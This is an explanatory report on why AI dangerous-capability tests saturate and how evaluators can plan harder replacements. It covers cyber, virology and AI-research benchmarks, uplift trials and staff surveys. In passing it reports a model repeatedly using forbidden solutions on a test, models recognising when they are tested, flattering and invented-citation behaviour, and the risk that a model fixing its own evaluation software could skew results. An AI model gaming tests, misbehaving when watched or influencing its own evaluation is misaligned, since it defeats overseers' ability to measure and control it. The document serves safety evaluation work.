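|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.7% | 35% |
| 90% | 5.3% | 10.5% |

Saturation of a dangerous-capability test removes a reason for confidence that a model is safe, but it is only weak evidence that the model is dangerous. A fail is very reassuring when few harmless models pass. Once nearly all of them pass, a pass raises the estimated probability that a model is dangerous only from 10% to 10.5%.

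The example allows for a 5% chance that a dangerous model fails anyway, perhaps because it refuses or is poorly prompted. To reduce that chance, Anthropic tests several versions of each model, including "helpful-only" versions without safety training, and often reports the best score. On its cyber tests, it counts a task as solved if any of 30 attempts succeeds, so a model that succeeds in only 7.4% of its attempts has a 90% chance of solving the task. This scoring makes a low result more convincing, but it also makes the test saturate sooner.

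Faulty tasks do more harm in a rule-out test than on a leaderboard, because they can make a capable model look safe. One of Anthropic's tests for a lower autonomy threshold uses 45 hard tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Opus 4.6 solved an average of 21.2, or 47%, just below the test's 50% cutoff. In the same month, OpenAI's audit found that many SWE-bench Verified tasks reject correct fixes. Anthropic describes its 45 tasks as valid, but if a few were faulty, the model may have scored below 50% because of them. The result mattered little in this case because Anthropic had already met the safeguard requirements for that autonomy threshold.

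Models also increasingly recognize when they are being tested, which makes scores harder to interpret even before a test saturates. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation the possibility that such recognition is more common than the company believes.

### Cybench and other cyber tests

In a capture-the-flag challenge, a participant breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text. Cybench, published in August 2024, collects 40 such challenges from four competitions, and Anthropic runs 37 of them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 60% per attempt, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 79%, and Opus 4.6, released little more than four months after Sonnet 4.5, solved 93%. With 30 attempts at each challenge, Opus 4.6 solved all 37. Cybench scores rose faster in 2025 than most forecasters expected, and they reached 90% within 18 months of the benchmark's publication.

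Anthropic concluded that it could no longer use its current benchmarks "to track capability progression". But not all of Opus 4.6's other cyber scores were at the ceiling. The model scored 66% on CyberGym and solved five of seven challenges that involved exploiting software on a remote server. The scores therefore don't fully support the claim that all the tests were saturated. The claim fits better with what Anthropic's staff saw while working with the model, including signs of abilities that they had expected only later and that the tests did not capture.

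Anthropic's policy sets no formal threshold for cyber abilities, so saturation did not invalidate any required finding that a model fell below one. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that this left safeguards to the company's discretion just as its measurements stopped being useful. According to Anthropic's card, the company was adding faster detection of misuse, considering real-time blocking of malicious traffic, and giving priority to harder tests. These steps partly answer the critique, but not its objection that nothing obliged Anthropic to act.

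One alternative to a benchmark is to have a model look for unknown flaws in real software. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) spent a week testing Opus 4.6 on hundreds of challenges and in real work with cyber specialists, and found new vulnerabilities in both open- and closed-source software. Such a search has no fixed answer key and no obvious ceiling. Finding real flaws is also much closer to the harm in question than solving a competition puzzle.

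In September 2026 OpenAI used evidence of this kind to conclude that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, the company's counterpart to Anthropic's policy (OpenAI, 2026). According to OpenAI, this means the model can, with suitable tools and access, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. In one expert-led test, Astra combined several new vulnerabilities to escape a browser's sandbox, which is meant to isolate web pages from the rest of the computer, and ran commands on the machine. Such a demonstration is strong evidence that a capability exists, but a failed search would be much weaker evidence that it doesn't, because the testers might have stopped too early or chosen the wrong software.

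Harder benchmarks have replaced Cybench, but at least one of them, ExploitBench, saturated quickly. On September 1, 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 did substantially better than Claude Opus 5 on almost all its cyber tests, including ExploitBench, so that test could still separate two strong models. The same month, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had scored 100% on it.

Evaluators may be able to learn more from the tests they already have. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* had an AI judge compare correct solutions on benchmarks that included Cybench and a second cyber benchmark. The method worked consistently well on cyber tasks, although the researchers could check it for only two half-year periods. It also needed full records of the model's work. Hiding the model's reasoning raised the squared error from 0.20 to 0.75, and hiding its use of tools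 raised it to 0.79. Developers of closed models often withhold the reasoning, which would make the method hard for outsiders to use. The method predicts success on harder challenges of the same kind, so it doesn't show how close a model is to causing real damage.

### Virology questions and other biology tests

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from the biosecurity organization SecureBio, uses questions that combine text and images. In the version Anthropic uses, a model has to select every correct statement and no incorrect ones. Experts average 22.1%, and Anthropic set its threshold at that level. Sonnet 4.5 scored 39.7%, Opus 4.5 scored 47.7% and Opus 4.6 scored 48.3%.

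More than half of the scale was left, so VCT had not saturated in the usual sense, but it was no longer useful as a rule-out test. A rule-out test is useful only until scores reach its threshold, which can be far below the ceiling. At a capability gain of 0.59 units a year, the capability-score equation implies that a test with a 22% threshold would stop supporting a rule-out 14 months before scores reached 90% if its slope were 5, and 31 months before if its slope were 2.3.

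No decision about Opus 4.6 depended on VCT. The test is for a lower weapons threshold, which concerns help for people with basic technical training, and Anthropic already applied the safeguards for that threshold. It had adopted them for Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, without being sure the model had crossed the threshold. VCT remained in use to describe what models know, and Anthropic's June *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 still lists it.

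The automated tests for CBRN-4, the higher threshold, were similarly limited, and Anthropic wrote that they "no longer provide meaningful signal for rule-out". On questions about unusual ways to modify harmless organisms, Opus 4.6 scored 60%, while biologists with PhDs had scored 14% on a subset. It was the first Claude model to pass the lower thresholds on all six tasks in a computational biology set, and it beat human experts on a separate benchmark of general computational biology.

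There is still a large gap between scoring well on these tests and causing harm, because making a weapon takes materials, laboratory work and a long series of steps that often fail. Anthropic reports that the experts it surveyed generally consider hands-on skill important, though some think others overstate it as a barrier. The company is unsure how help measured in a test translates to the real world, and estimates this with a probabilistic model. It also doesn't know what score on the unusual-biology questions should count as a pass. Comparing each model only with the one before it would not solve this, because many small increases could add up to a dangerous capability without any single one standing out.

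### Human uplift trials and expert red-teaming

For CBRN-4, Anthropic therefore relied mainly on human uplift trials and expert red-teaming. An uplift trial measures how much better people do on a difficult task with the model. In expert red-teaming, specialists question the model and judge whether it could help an attacker.

In the first uplift trial, 20 molecular biologists with PhDs had up to 20 hours over three days to write plans for new biological procedures. The group that used Claude scored about twice as high as the group that had only the internet. Anthropic had decided in advance to consider the result worrying only if the difference was significant and at least some participants fully succeeded. The trial did not meet the second condition, because the graders did not broadly judge any plan highly creative or likely to succeed.

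Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 did not differ significantly in this trial, but the trial could easily have missed a real difference. With ten people in each group, it could reliably detect only very large differences, of about 1.3 standard deviations or more.

In the second trial, PhD-level experts wrote a step-by-step protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. Graders counted critical failures, the errors that would stop the protocol from working, out of a possible 18.

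| Model | Days allowed | Average score | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 0.50 | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 0.52 | 6.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 | 0.61 | 5.6 |

The results rise exactly in line with the time allowed. Opus 4.6 looks less helpful than its predecessor, but its users had one less day, which Anthropic acknowledges may explain some of the difference. The trial therefore can't show which of the two models is more dangerous.

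Anthropic also changed the threshold. In earlier rounds, it had said that an average below 4.5 critical failures would be an important signal of growing capability. For Opus 4.6, it required an average below 1.8. The change made it harder for a model to count as dangerous, and it came after Opus 4.5 had averaged 5.6, close to the old threshold. Fixing a threshold in advance is supposed to prevent such adjustments. Anthropic says that further analysis and expert advice showed the new figure better matches the problems people face when they turn a protocol into laboratory work. That is plausible, since a protocol with four critical errors would probably fail. Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 failures, which is above both thresholds, so the change did not affect its result, but it could affect a later model's.

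Uplift trials also take so long that Anthropic ran them on an earlier version of Opus 4.6. It used scores on the automated tests to check that this version was about as capable as the released one, but saturated tests are poorly suited for this comparison.

More than a dozen experts red-teamed Opus 4.6 and found it useful for summarizing research and producing many ideas quickly. But it invented citations, agreed too readily with its users and was poor at telling promising ideas from implausible ones. Findings like these identify specific weaknesses that a score does not, but they are harder to compare across models and depend on who the experts are.

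By September 2026, Anthropic relied heavily on models' remaining weaknesses to rule out dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 uses two newer categories, CB-1 for help with known chemical and biological weapons and CB-2 for help with novel ones. Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities and releases it with expanded biological safeguards, so it no longer needs a test to rule them out. It judges that Opus 5.5 lacks CB-2 capabilities because the model did not improve on several weaknesses that had been disqualifying in Mythos 5.1 and that limit its ability to replace scarce human experts. This reasoning can hold even if any one benchmark saturates, but it could fail suddenly if a new model no longer had those weaknesses.

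Safeguards also let a developer release one model on different terms. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products are the same underlying model. Fable has strong cyber and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organizations must apply for access to Mythos.

### Developers' tests of AI research ability

Anthropic had two suites of tests for AI R&D-4. In the first, a model improves machine-learning code or solves a demanding programming problem, usually with an expert's result as the threshold. The second consists of small research projects like those Anthropic's researchers have done. The table gives the best result where Anthropic reports one.

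| Test | Threshold | Claude Opus 4.6 | Crossed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up low-level computing code | 100 times faster | 427 times | yes |
| Speed up the training of a small language model | 4 times faster | 34 times | yes |
| Improve a weaker model's play in a text game | 0.9 | 0.975 | yes |
| Train a simulated four-legged robot | 12 | 22.0 | yes |
| Forecast a time series, hard version | error of 5.3 or less | 5.86 | no |
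| Write a compiler for a new language, complex tests | 90% | 65.8% | no |
| Second suite, weighted average | 0.60 | 0.61 | yes |

Anthropic stopped using the first suite to rule out AI R&D-4 even though two thresholds had not been reached. A clear failure on a test rules out AI R&D-4 only if the test measures something that an entry-level researcher must be able to do. A competent researcher might well fail to write an unusual compiler, so failing that test is weak evidence about the job as a whole. The tests were also too short to show whether a model can manage a project that takes weeks. Anthropic equates most of the thresholds that Opus 4.6 crossed with about eight hours of expert work or less, and the compiler threshold with 40 hours.

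The first result in the table shows how much elicitation matters. With Anthropic's standard setup, Opus 4.6 made the code 190 times faster. An experimental setup, with different software around the same model, raised the speedup to 427 times, above the level that Anthropic equates with 40 hours of expert work. A developer that had tried only the standard setup would have underestimated the model. High scores can also mislead. Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 had repeatedly used forbidden solutions in two parts of this test.

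The suite was saturated by April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview exceeded the best human performance on all the automated research tasks, according to *Section 2*, an online summary of the model's system card. *Section 2* also reports that Anthropic still judged the model to be below the threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model.

### The staff survey and its critics

With the benchmarks no longer decisive, Anthropic based its conclusion about Opus 4.6 mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. It asked them whether three months of better software and tools would probably make the model a full replacement for an entry-level researcher. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two thought the model could already do the job. Anthropic contacted the five who gave the latter two answers because some of their responses seemed inconsistent. For example,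 some also thought the model was unlikely to manage week-long tasks even with human help. All five either had a different threshold in mind or became more pessimistic on reflection, and Anthropic reported the result as 0 of 16.

The follow-up probably corrected some real misunderstandings. But Anthropic mentions no similar check on the 11 whose answers supported release, and correcting errors in only one direction biases a survey. The sample was also so small that even a true result of 0 of 16 would be compatible with as many as 17% of similar staff believing the model could replace a researcher. The respondents also worked for Anthropic, which wanted to release the model, although it asked them because they knew the job in detail.

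The blogger Mowshowitz wrote in *Claude Opus 4.6* that the formal tests no longer revealed much and that the release decision relied on "vibes and holistic ad hoc conclusions". Mowshowitz agreed with the decision and considered other companies' systems worse, but argued that the process would not reliably give the right answer for stronger models.

Anthropic largely accepted that the evidence was weak. It called its position a "gray zone" and expected models to cross the AI R&D-4 threshold soon. A model that crosses it needs a sabotage risk report and certain security measures. Anthropic already had those measures in place, and when it released Opus 4.5 it had promised to write such a report for every more capable frontier model. It therefore applied the AI R&D-4 safeguards without concluding that the model had crossed the threshold, so that compliance would not depend on a subjective judgment.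 This is the best answer to critics of the survey, because an error in the survey would not leave a required safeguard missing. The approach works only while Anthropic can afford the next level of safeguards and has them ready.

Saturation also made Anthropic more dependent on the model it was testing. Under time pressure, staff used Opus 4.6 to fix problems in the software used to evaluate that same model. Anthropic acknowledged that a model with harmful goals could use this access to influence the results, but considered the risk small because it had found no sign of such goals in Opus 4.6.

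Anthropic's conclusions became firmer even though later models were far stronger. In September, Anthropic wrote that Opus 5.5 was "far from substituting" for its research scientists and engineers, and that its measures did not show AI causing a sustained doubling of the pace of development. Some of this change may come from a different standard. The February question was about entry-level researchers, and the August *Risk Report* lists an updated threshold for automating AI research.

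Measuring the pace of development avoids the ceiling of a fixed test, but the result is hard to interpret. In the February survey, the median staff member reported being twice as productive with Opus 4.6. That does not mean research went twice as fast, because experiments also need computing time and people tend to misjudge their own productivity. Outsiders have trouble checking either figure. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) disputes Anthropic's most recent finding on automated research under a heading that accuses the company of gaslighting its readers.

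### The limits of METR's task set

METR has run into the same shortage of long tasks. To estimate a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't. By early 2026 the longest tasks took people about 30 hours, and Opus 4.6 could do some of the hardest. Lee reports that METR estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The top of that range is 13 times the bottom, a difference equal to about 15 months of progress at one doubling every four months. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate to something like 8 or 20 hours.

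METR's estimates become vague at the upper end, rather than bunching together like ordinary benchmark scores, because no harder tasks remain for the model to fail. Ruling out a dangerous capability depends on that upper limit.

Longer tasks would restore the limit, but they are expensive, and few experienced programmers can take weeks off work to be timed on them. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on one 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Lee estimates that adding tasks of 40, 80, 160 hours and more would keep the test useful for at least another couple of years. If the longest new task took 160 hours, the gain might be only about ten months, because going from 30 to 160 hours takes 2.4 doublings at the faster pace.

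Longer tasks would also have to resemble real work more closely. METR's tasks are self-contained and have answers that a computer or grader can check, while workplace projects involve other people, changing goals and disagreement about what counts as success. A long time horizon on METR's tasks could therefore overstate a model's ability to run such projects.

METR's next evaluations relied less and less on its task set. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier evaluations. METR could not set an upper limit on the model's abilities and wrote that it would need more hard tasks to do so from testing alone. METR still thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. It based this partly on how the model worked. The model sometimes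 misread subtle instructions and, in an open-ended research task, chose poor measures of success.

In September, METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 mainly using information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR had access to the model for ten working days and ran only a few tests of its own. For Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) based its view of the model's progress mainly on one task, speeding up the training of a small language model on a limited budget, along with another questionnaire and interview. It judged the model substantially better than Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers and thought it unlikely, with some uncertainty, that the model could fully automate AI research.

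This supports Anthropic's conclusion only in part, because a model could fall well short of full automation and still double the pace of development. METR's judgment also depends on information from the developer. METR received no payment for these assessments and approved the final text, but Anthropic could review and edit the summaries before publication. For a broader view, METR refers readers to its separate assessment of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, for which it had much more internal information.

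## Planning tests that will still be informative when needed

METR lacked hard enough tasks when Claude Mythos 5 was ready for testing. Nobody can write and check month-long tasks in the ten working days that an evaluator may get with a new model, so work on such a test has to begin before anyone knows how strong the model will be. How early it has to begin depends on how long the test takes to prepare and how fast models are improving.

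### A test that takes nine months to build

Suppose an organization starts building a test when the best model can solve 20% of the planned tasks, and construction takes nine months. The benchmark's slope α is 5, and the best models gain g = 0.55 capability units a year, the average rate from 2023 to late 2025.

Under the capability-score equation, the log-odds of the best score, ln(score/(1 − score)), rise by αg a year, which here is 2.75, or 0.229 a month. A score of 20% has log-odds of −1.39. Nine months later, when the test is released, the log-odds are −1.39 + 9 × 0.229 = 0.68, a score of 66%. A score of 90% has log-odds of ln 9 = 2.20, so the best score passes 90% (2.20 − 0.68)/0.229 = 6.6 months after release.

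The general formula, with s₀ for the best score when construction begins, is

useful life = [ln 9 − ln(s₀/(1 − s₀))]/(αg) − lead time

The organization therefore spends nine months building a test that lasts 6.6 months. If a new leading model comes out every three months, the test covers two of them. To always have a working test, the organization must release a new one every 6.6 months, so it must have an average of 9/6.6 = 1.4 tests under construction. This means it is always building one test, and about a third of the time it is building two.

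An error in g changes this plan a lot. The table uses the ends of Ho and colleagues' 95% confidence interval for g, 0.45 and 0.67, and a rate twice the central estimate.

| g (units a year) | Best score at release | Months from release to 90% | Tests under construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 57% | 10.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.55 | 66% | 6.6 | 1.4 |
| 0.67 | 76% | 3.8 | 2.3 |
| 1.1 | 94% | none | no number is enough |

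At the doubled rate, the best model passes 90% five weeks before the test comes out. Building more tests of the same kind in parallel would not help, because each would already be saturated when it came out. The test's useful life reaches zero at g = 0.96, about 1.7 times the expected rate.

The useful life is so sensitive to the rate of progress because the lead time is fixed. Faster progress shortens the 15.6 months from the start of construction to saturation, but the nine-month lead time stays the same, so all the lost time comes out of the remaining 6.6 months. If progress is 22% faster than forecast, the useful life is 42% shorter.

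A rule-out test stops being informative even sooner. If its threshold is 50%, the best model in the example crosses it six months after construction begins, three months before the test is finished.

### When to start a replacement and how hard to aim

To avoid a gap, the organization must start a replacement one lead time before the current test reaches 90%. With the lead time T in years, the best score at that moment is

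σ(ln 9 − αgT)

At the expected rate this is 53%, which models reach before the current test is released. At g = 0.67 it is 42%, and at the doubled rate it is 13%. An organization that waits for a score of about 80% before planning a successor will be without a working test for months.

It can also make the test harder. For the test to stay useful for 6.6 months at the doubled rate, the best model must score only 0.7% on its tasks when construction begins. The next table compares both designs at the expected rate of progress and at twice that rate.

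| Best score when construction begins | Expected rate (0.55) | Doubled rate (1.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 66% at release, lasts 6.6 months | 94% at release, already saturated |
| 0.7% | 5% at release, lasts 22 months | 30% at release, lasts 6.6 months |

If the organization prepares for fast progress and progress is slow, scores on the harder test stay below 10% for the first three months, and the test is then informative for another 19 months. If it prepares for slow progress and progress is fast, the easier test is never informative. A developer that has no informative test when a dangerous model arrives may release the model with too few safeguards, which is much worse than paying for a test that is too hard for a few months. A safety planner should therefore use the fast end of the forecast range.

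The doubled rate is also within that range, because it is about the rate we would see if METR's estimate of a recent acceleration held for the best models generally.

Aiming that far ahead is expensive. By Ho and colleagues' conversion between capability and time horizon, tasks that the best model solves 20% of the time take people about three times as long as tasks it solves half the time, and tasks it solves 0.7% of the time take about 40 times as long. For a model with a 12-hour time horizon, those are tasks of 33 hours and 470 hours, and the latter is about 12 working weeks. At METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour, timing one person on one 470-hour task would cost more than $23,000. The builders also could not confirm the difficulty from scores, since 0.7% of a 300-question test is two questions.

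In a rule-out test, the threat also limits how difficult the tasks can usefully be, because a model can fail a task that is harder than the harm in question and still be dangerous. Within that limit, the planner can start earlier or widen the spread of difficulty. With a slope of 2.3, similar to GPQA Diamond's, and the same 20% at the start, the test would last 25 months at the expected rate and eight months at the doubled rate. But it would need nearly five times as many questions to separate two similar models.

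### Adversarial rounds and refreshed questions

Kiela and colleagues built Dynabench, a platform for replacing fixed tests with rounds of questions written to fool a model. A person writes a question and immediately sees the model's answer. If the answer seems wrong, other people check that the question is valid and that the model really failed. The questions that pass make up one round of the benchmark. Researchers then train a stronger model, partly on those questions, and people try to fool it in the next round.

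The method keeps questions slightly too hard for the current best model without requiring a forecast. Such questions were hard for the models of the period. GPT-3, for example, scored near chance on one adversarial test. The method can also shorten the lead time. If a round took two months instead of nine, the test in the planning example would last 13.6 months at the expected rate and 5.8 months at double that rate.

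But choosing questions because one model fails them makes a test look harder for other models than it is. Some of the failures are bad luck, and the same model would get those questions right on a second attempt. Others come from a quirk that the next model may not share. The method also depends on people finding valid questions that the best model gets wrong, which takes more expertise every year. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* notes that adversarial and continuously updated tests cost much more to run than the alternatives.

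Live benchmarks replace their questions on a schedule. This removes most leaks, but it does little to extend a benchmark's useful life if the new questions are as easy as the old ones. First Proof (2026), for example, tests AI on new research problems in mathematics. Its third batch, in October, had ten problems whose known solutions were at most 12 pages long. Thirty experts met for two days to grade the anonymized answers. The best system, ProofCouncil, solved nine problems and GPT-6 Astra on its own solved seven, each two more than in the previous batch. Each problem was solved by at least one system. With only ten problems, either gain could be due to chance, but the batch leaves little room to measure further improvement. The project plans another batch for January 2027.

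OpenAI did something similar with ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks. After GPT-6 Astra's perfect score, OpenAI was concerned that models had seen the older flaws in training, so it built an internal version with flaws from June to August 2026. New flaws can show whether a perfect score came from memory, but if the model can exploit them too, the test still can't measure further improvement. Astra scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, a harder test of the same skill.

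A new version of a benchmark can also be harder. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) uses larger programming tasks than version 1.1, with reference solutions that change 89% more lines of code, and grades them more strictly.

| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |

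The revision lowered the top score by 9 points, which delays saturation only briefly. At a gain of 0.59 units a year, models would regain those points in six weeks on a test with a slope of 5, or in three months on one with a slope of 2.3. But the gap between the first and fourth models in the table grew from 7 points to 19, so the new version is more useful for ranking current models than its modest drop in scores suggests.

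### MirrorCode and adjustable difficulty

Some kinds of task come in almost any size. Tom Adamczewski of Epoch AI looked for a task like this in software and built MirrorCode with METR. In MirrorCode, a model must recreate an existing command-line program from its documentation, sample tests and a version that it can run but not read. The copy must produce exactly the same output as the original on every test, including hidden tests, which make up about a third of the total. Command-line programs range from utilities with a few dozen lines of code to compilers with millions, so in principle a benchmark builder can keep raising the difficulty without inventing a new kind of task.

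Adamczewski said in an Epoch AI podcast that models had saturated many of MirrorCode's early tasks before the benchmark was finished, although it was meant to be very hard. In April 2026, two months before the full launch, Rein (2026) presented the preliminary results in *MirrorCode* as evidence that AI could already do some coding tasks that take weeks. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 reproduced a biology toolkit of about 16,000 lines in 14 hours for $251, failing one of 2,001 tests. The researchers believe a programmer without AI would need between 2 and 17 weeks, but nobody has timed one.

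Because the design was adjustable, the builders could respond without starting again. Of the benchmark's 25 target programs, the public leaderboard uses only the 15 medium and large ones, each in two programming languages. Epoch AI counts a task as solved only if every test passes. Models had not solved all of these tasks when the benchmark launched.

But larger tasks take longer to run. One run on one of the largest programs took 19 days and cost $2,600, so an evaluator with ten working days could not have finished it. The leaderboard limits each run to seven days. A planner who uses larger tasks to extend a test's life must either get earlier access to the model or accept that a failure may only mean time ran out.

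The programs are also open source, though three are private, and models have probably seen the code of many of them. Memorization can't explain all the results, because models solved some programs that a check found no sign they had memorized and failed on others they had partly memorized. Even a perfect score would cover only software with an exact specification, which leaves out much of what an AI researcher or an attacker has to work out alone.

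### Unsolved problems

A test made of problems that nobody has solved has no answer key to leak. Epoch AI's FrontierMath: Open Problems had 50 such problems by the end of July 2026. Mathematicians proposed them, and three editors judged whether each was interesting enough. A problem in the lowest of the four tiers of importance must be at least ten years old, and at least two independent teams must have worked on it.

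Each problem comes with a program that checks proposed solutions. This works because the problems mostly ask for an object, such as a matrix with certain properties, that is hard to find but easy to check. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* acknowledges that this format excludes many important questions and that AI may be especially good at the kind it includes.

The benchmark does not saturate in the usual way, because Epoch AI publishes no percentage scores and retires each problem once AI solves it. A later model could already know the solution. The benchmark's ceiling is also unknown, and Epoch AI guesses that between 10% and 40% of the problems have no solution that its programs could confirm. If progress stopped after AI had solved 30 of the 50 problems, nobody could tell whether the rest were too hard for the models or had no solution the programs could confirm.

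Epoch AI instead wants to count AI's successes against a fixed set of problems, because a famous result shows that AI can solve one hard problem but not how many others it failed to solve. Even this count requires judgment. When a team that included Claude reported a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a long-sought grid of plus and minus ones, Epoch AI provisionally credited AI. A day earlier, it had credited people with solving another problem because the team could not separate its own ideas from the AI's. Epoch AI added a third label for joint solutions in September, according to the change log in its *FrontierMath*. It also removed several problems, two of them because the checking programs could have missed correct solutions.

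Unsolved problems may not last long either. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, December 2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months. If the rest were resolved at the same rate, half of the original 100 would be resolved after 11 months and 90% after three years. The problems that remain unsolved longest are probably harder, which would slow the rate, but models are also getting better.

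For now, scores on FrontierMath Erdős, Epoch AI's other set of open problems, are very low. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems (3%) in the official run, which cost about $20,000. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that further attempts with larger budgets and different setups raised the total to five (7%), and that all the attempts together cost over $220,000. As solutions become public, Epoch AI plans to compare models only on problems that were still unsolved when their training data ended. This protects the comparison from contamination but leaves fewer problems in the test.

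The closest equivalent for a dangerous capability is a search for unknown flaws in real software. In both cases, a failure gives little information about how close the model came to succeeding, so a planner who needs to rule out a capability also needs easier tasks.

### Small trial versions

Greg Burnham of Epoch AI recommends releasing a few of the hardest tasks early and watching how models do on them while building the rest of the test. If models solve them, the builders can change course before spending most of the budget. Even earlier, they can give one task to a coding agent by hand. Burnham sees the most risk in projects that need six months of programming before they have a single working example.

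In the planning example, a trial four months after construction begins, and five months before the planned release, would usually distinguish the expected rate from the doubled one. The best model should by then score 38% at the expected rate and 61% at the doubled one, and a score on 30 representative trial tasks has a standard error of about 9 points. After two months the expected scores are 28% and 38%, which are too close to distinguish reliably with 30 tasks. The trial measures how fast scores rise on these particular tasks, which is the product αg, so the builders don't need separate estimates of the slope and the pace of progress.

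Trials have drawbacks. Public trial tasks can leak, so builders may prefer to run them privately. A trial made only of the hardest tasks estimates the full test's score less accurately, although it is a better check on whether scores will still have room to improve. A jump like the one that came with reasoning models could also still happen in the last five months.

### Getting more from a saturated test

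When a replacement test is late, evaluators can instead compare models' correct solutions on the old one. The October 2026 experiment in *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* simulated this with 15 existing benchmarks in science, mathematics, programming and cybersecurity.

The researchers grouped models by the half-year of their release. For each period, they called a question saturated if the three strongest models of the previous half-year had all answered it correctly. They used the other, harder questions only to measure the new models' true ability. An AI judge read pairs of correct solutions to up to 100 saturated questions and decided which solution in each pair came from the more capable model. The researchers used comparisons among older models, whose ability was known, to work out how to convert the judge's choices into an ability estimate.

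The table shows the average squared error for 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026. Because the saturated scores can't separate the new models, the baseline assigns each one the average ability of the previous half-year's models.

| Method | All | Science | Mathematics | Programming | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.37 | 0.65 | 1.32 | 2.14 | 1.39 |
| Text features, such as length | 0.86 | 0.43 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 1.57 |
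| Numerical representation of the text | 1.01 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 1.69 | 1.29 |
| Judge rates one solution at a time | 1.01 | 0.31 | 0.85 | 1.41 | 1.48 |
| Judge compares pairs | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.14 | 0.26 |

Comparing pairs reduced the squared error 5.3-fold, so the typical error fell by a little more than half, from 1.17 to 0.51 ability units. The best open model in cybersecurity gained about 0.8 units in half a year, and at that rate an error of 0.51 equals roughly four months of progress. The baseline assumes no progress, so a forecaster who extended the trend would probably beat it too, and would gain less from the judge than the fivefold figure suggests.

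The method has strengths for safety work. It did best on programming and cybersecurity, the two fields where its advantage over the baseline was statistically significant. Its errors did not grow when the new models were much stronger than the old ones. It also beat the baseline for all six closed models in a separate programming test, even with the models' reasoning hidden.

It was much less reliable in earlier periods. In science and mathematics, it did no better than the baseline in four of ten trials. The worst failure came in early 2025, when judges that predated the first reasoning models assessed those models in mathematics. The judges placed five reasoning models 2.1 to 3.0 units too low, with a squared error of 6.20, compared with 0.24 for three other models. Hiding the long reasoning from the judges cut the error only to 3.37, a reduction that could be due to chance. Showing judges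 more solutions doesn't reliably fix such errors, because a judge with a consistent bias repeats it each time.

This weakens the method as a backup when tests are late. A new kind of model can saturate a test months earlier than forecast, as happened in September 2024, and it is also the kind an older judge is most likely to underestimate. An evaluator could use the method to track gradual improvement between releases of the same kind of model, but shouldn't be reassured by a low estimate for a new kind.

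### The dispute over whether benchmarks can keep up

In the Epoch AI podcast episode *Are AI benchmarks doomed*, the host put to Burnham and Adamczewski the pessimists' case that good benchmarks now cost millions of dollars and last a year or two at best. On this view, development time may be a bigger problem than money, because a team can spend six months on a test that models saturate before it is finished. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) supports this concern by concluding that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

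Adamczewski accepts that costs will rise but expects the results to become more valuable too, because knowing AI's limits matters more as AI becomes more capable. If only one benchmark remained unsaturated, it would be very valuable. Burnham suggests comparing benchmark budgets with AI companies' revenue, and calls the present a "golden age of benchmarking" because there is so much more to measure. Burnham thinks any useful task that a model still fails after half a day of serious attempts could be the start of a new benchmark.

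This answers the objection about money better than the one about time. Benchmark builders can hire more people to write tasks in parallel, but some steps must be done in order. Adamczewski guesses that AI already doubles the speed of the technical work, but warns that people are bad at estimating this. Burnham finds AI much less helpful for choosing good problems and personally reviews every entry in Open Problems.

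In the planning example, if AI halved the lead time to four and a half months while g also doubled, models would again score 66% at release, but the test would last only 3.3 months. The organization would still need one or two tests under construction at any time, but it would have to finish twice as many each year. If g doubled but AI doubled the speed of only half the work, the lead time would be 6.75 months and the test would last about one month. Benchmark building can therefore keep pace only if AI speeds up nearly all of the work, including choosing and reviewing tasks.

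Burnham also argues that a test can be worth building even if models saturate it on release. Before MirrorCode, for example, people could only guess whether models could rebuild large programs on their own. A high score shows that they can, and a team that began building the test four months earlier also learns how far models came in that time.

That is a good argument for a benchmark meant to describe progress, but it is incomplete for a rule-out test. A near-perfect score at release may be reason enough to add safeguards, yet the developer still can't tell whether they are strong enough.
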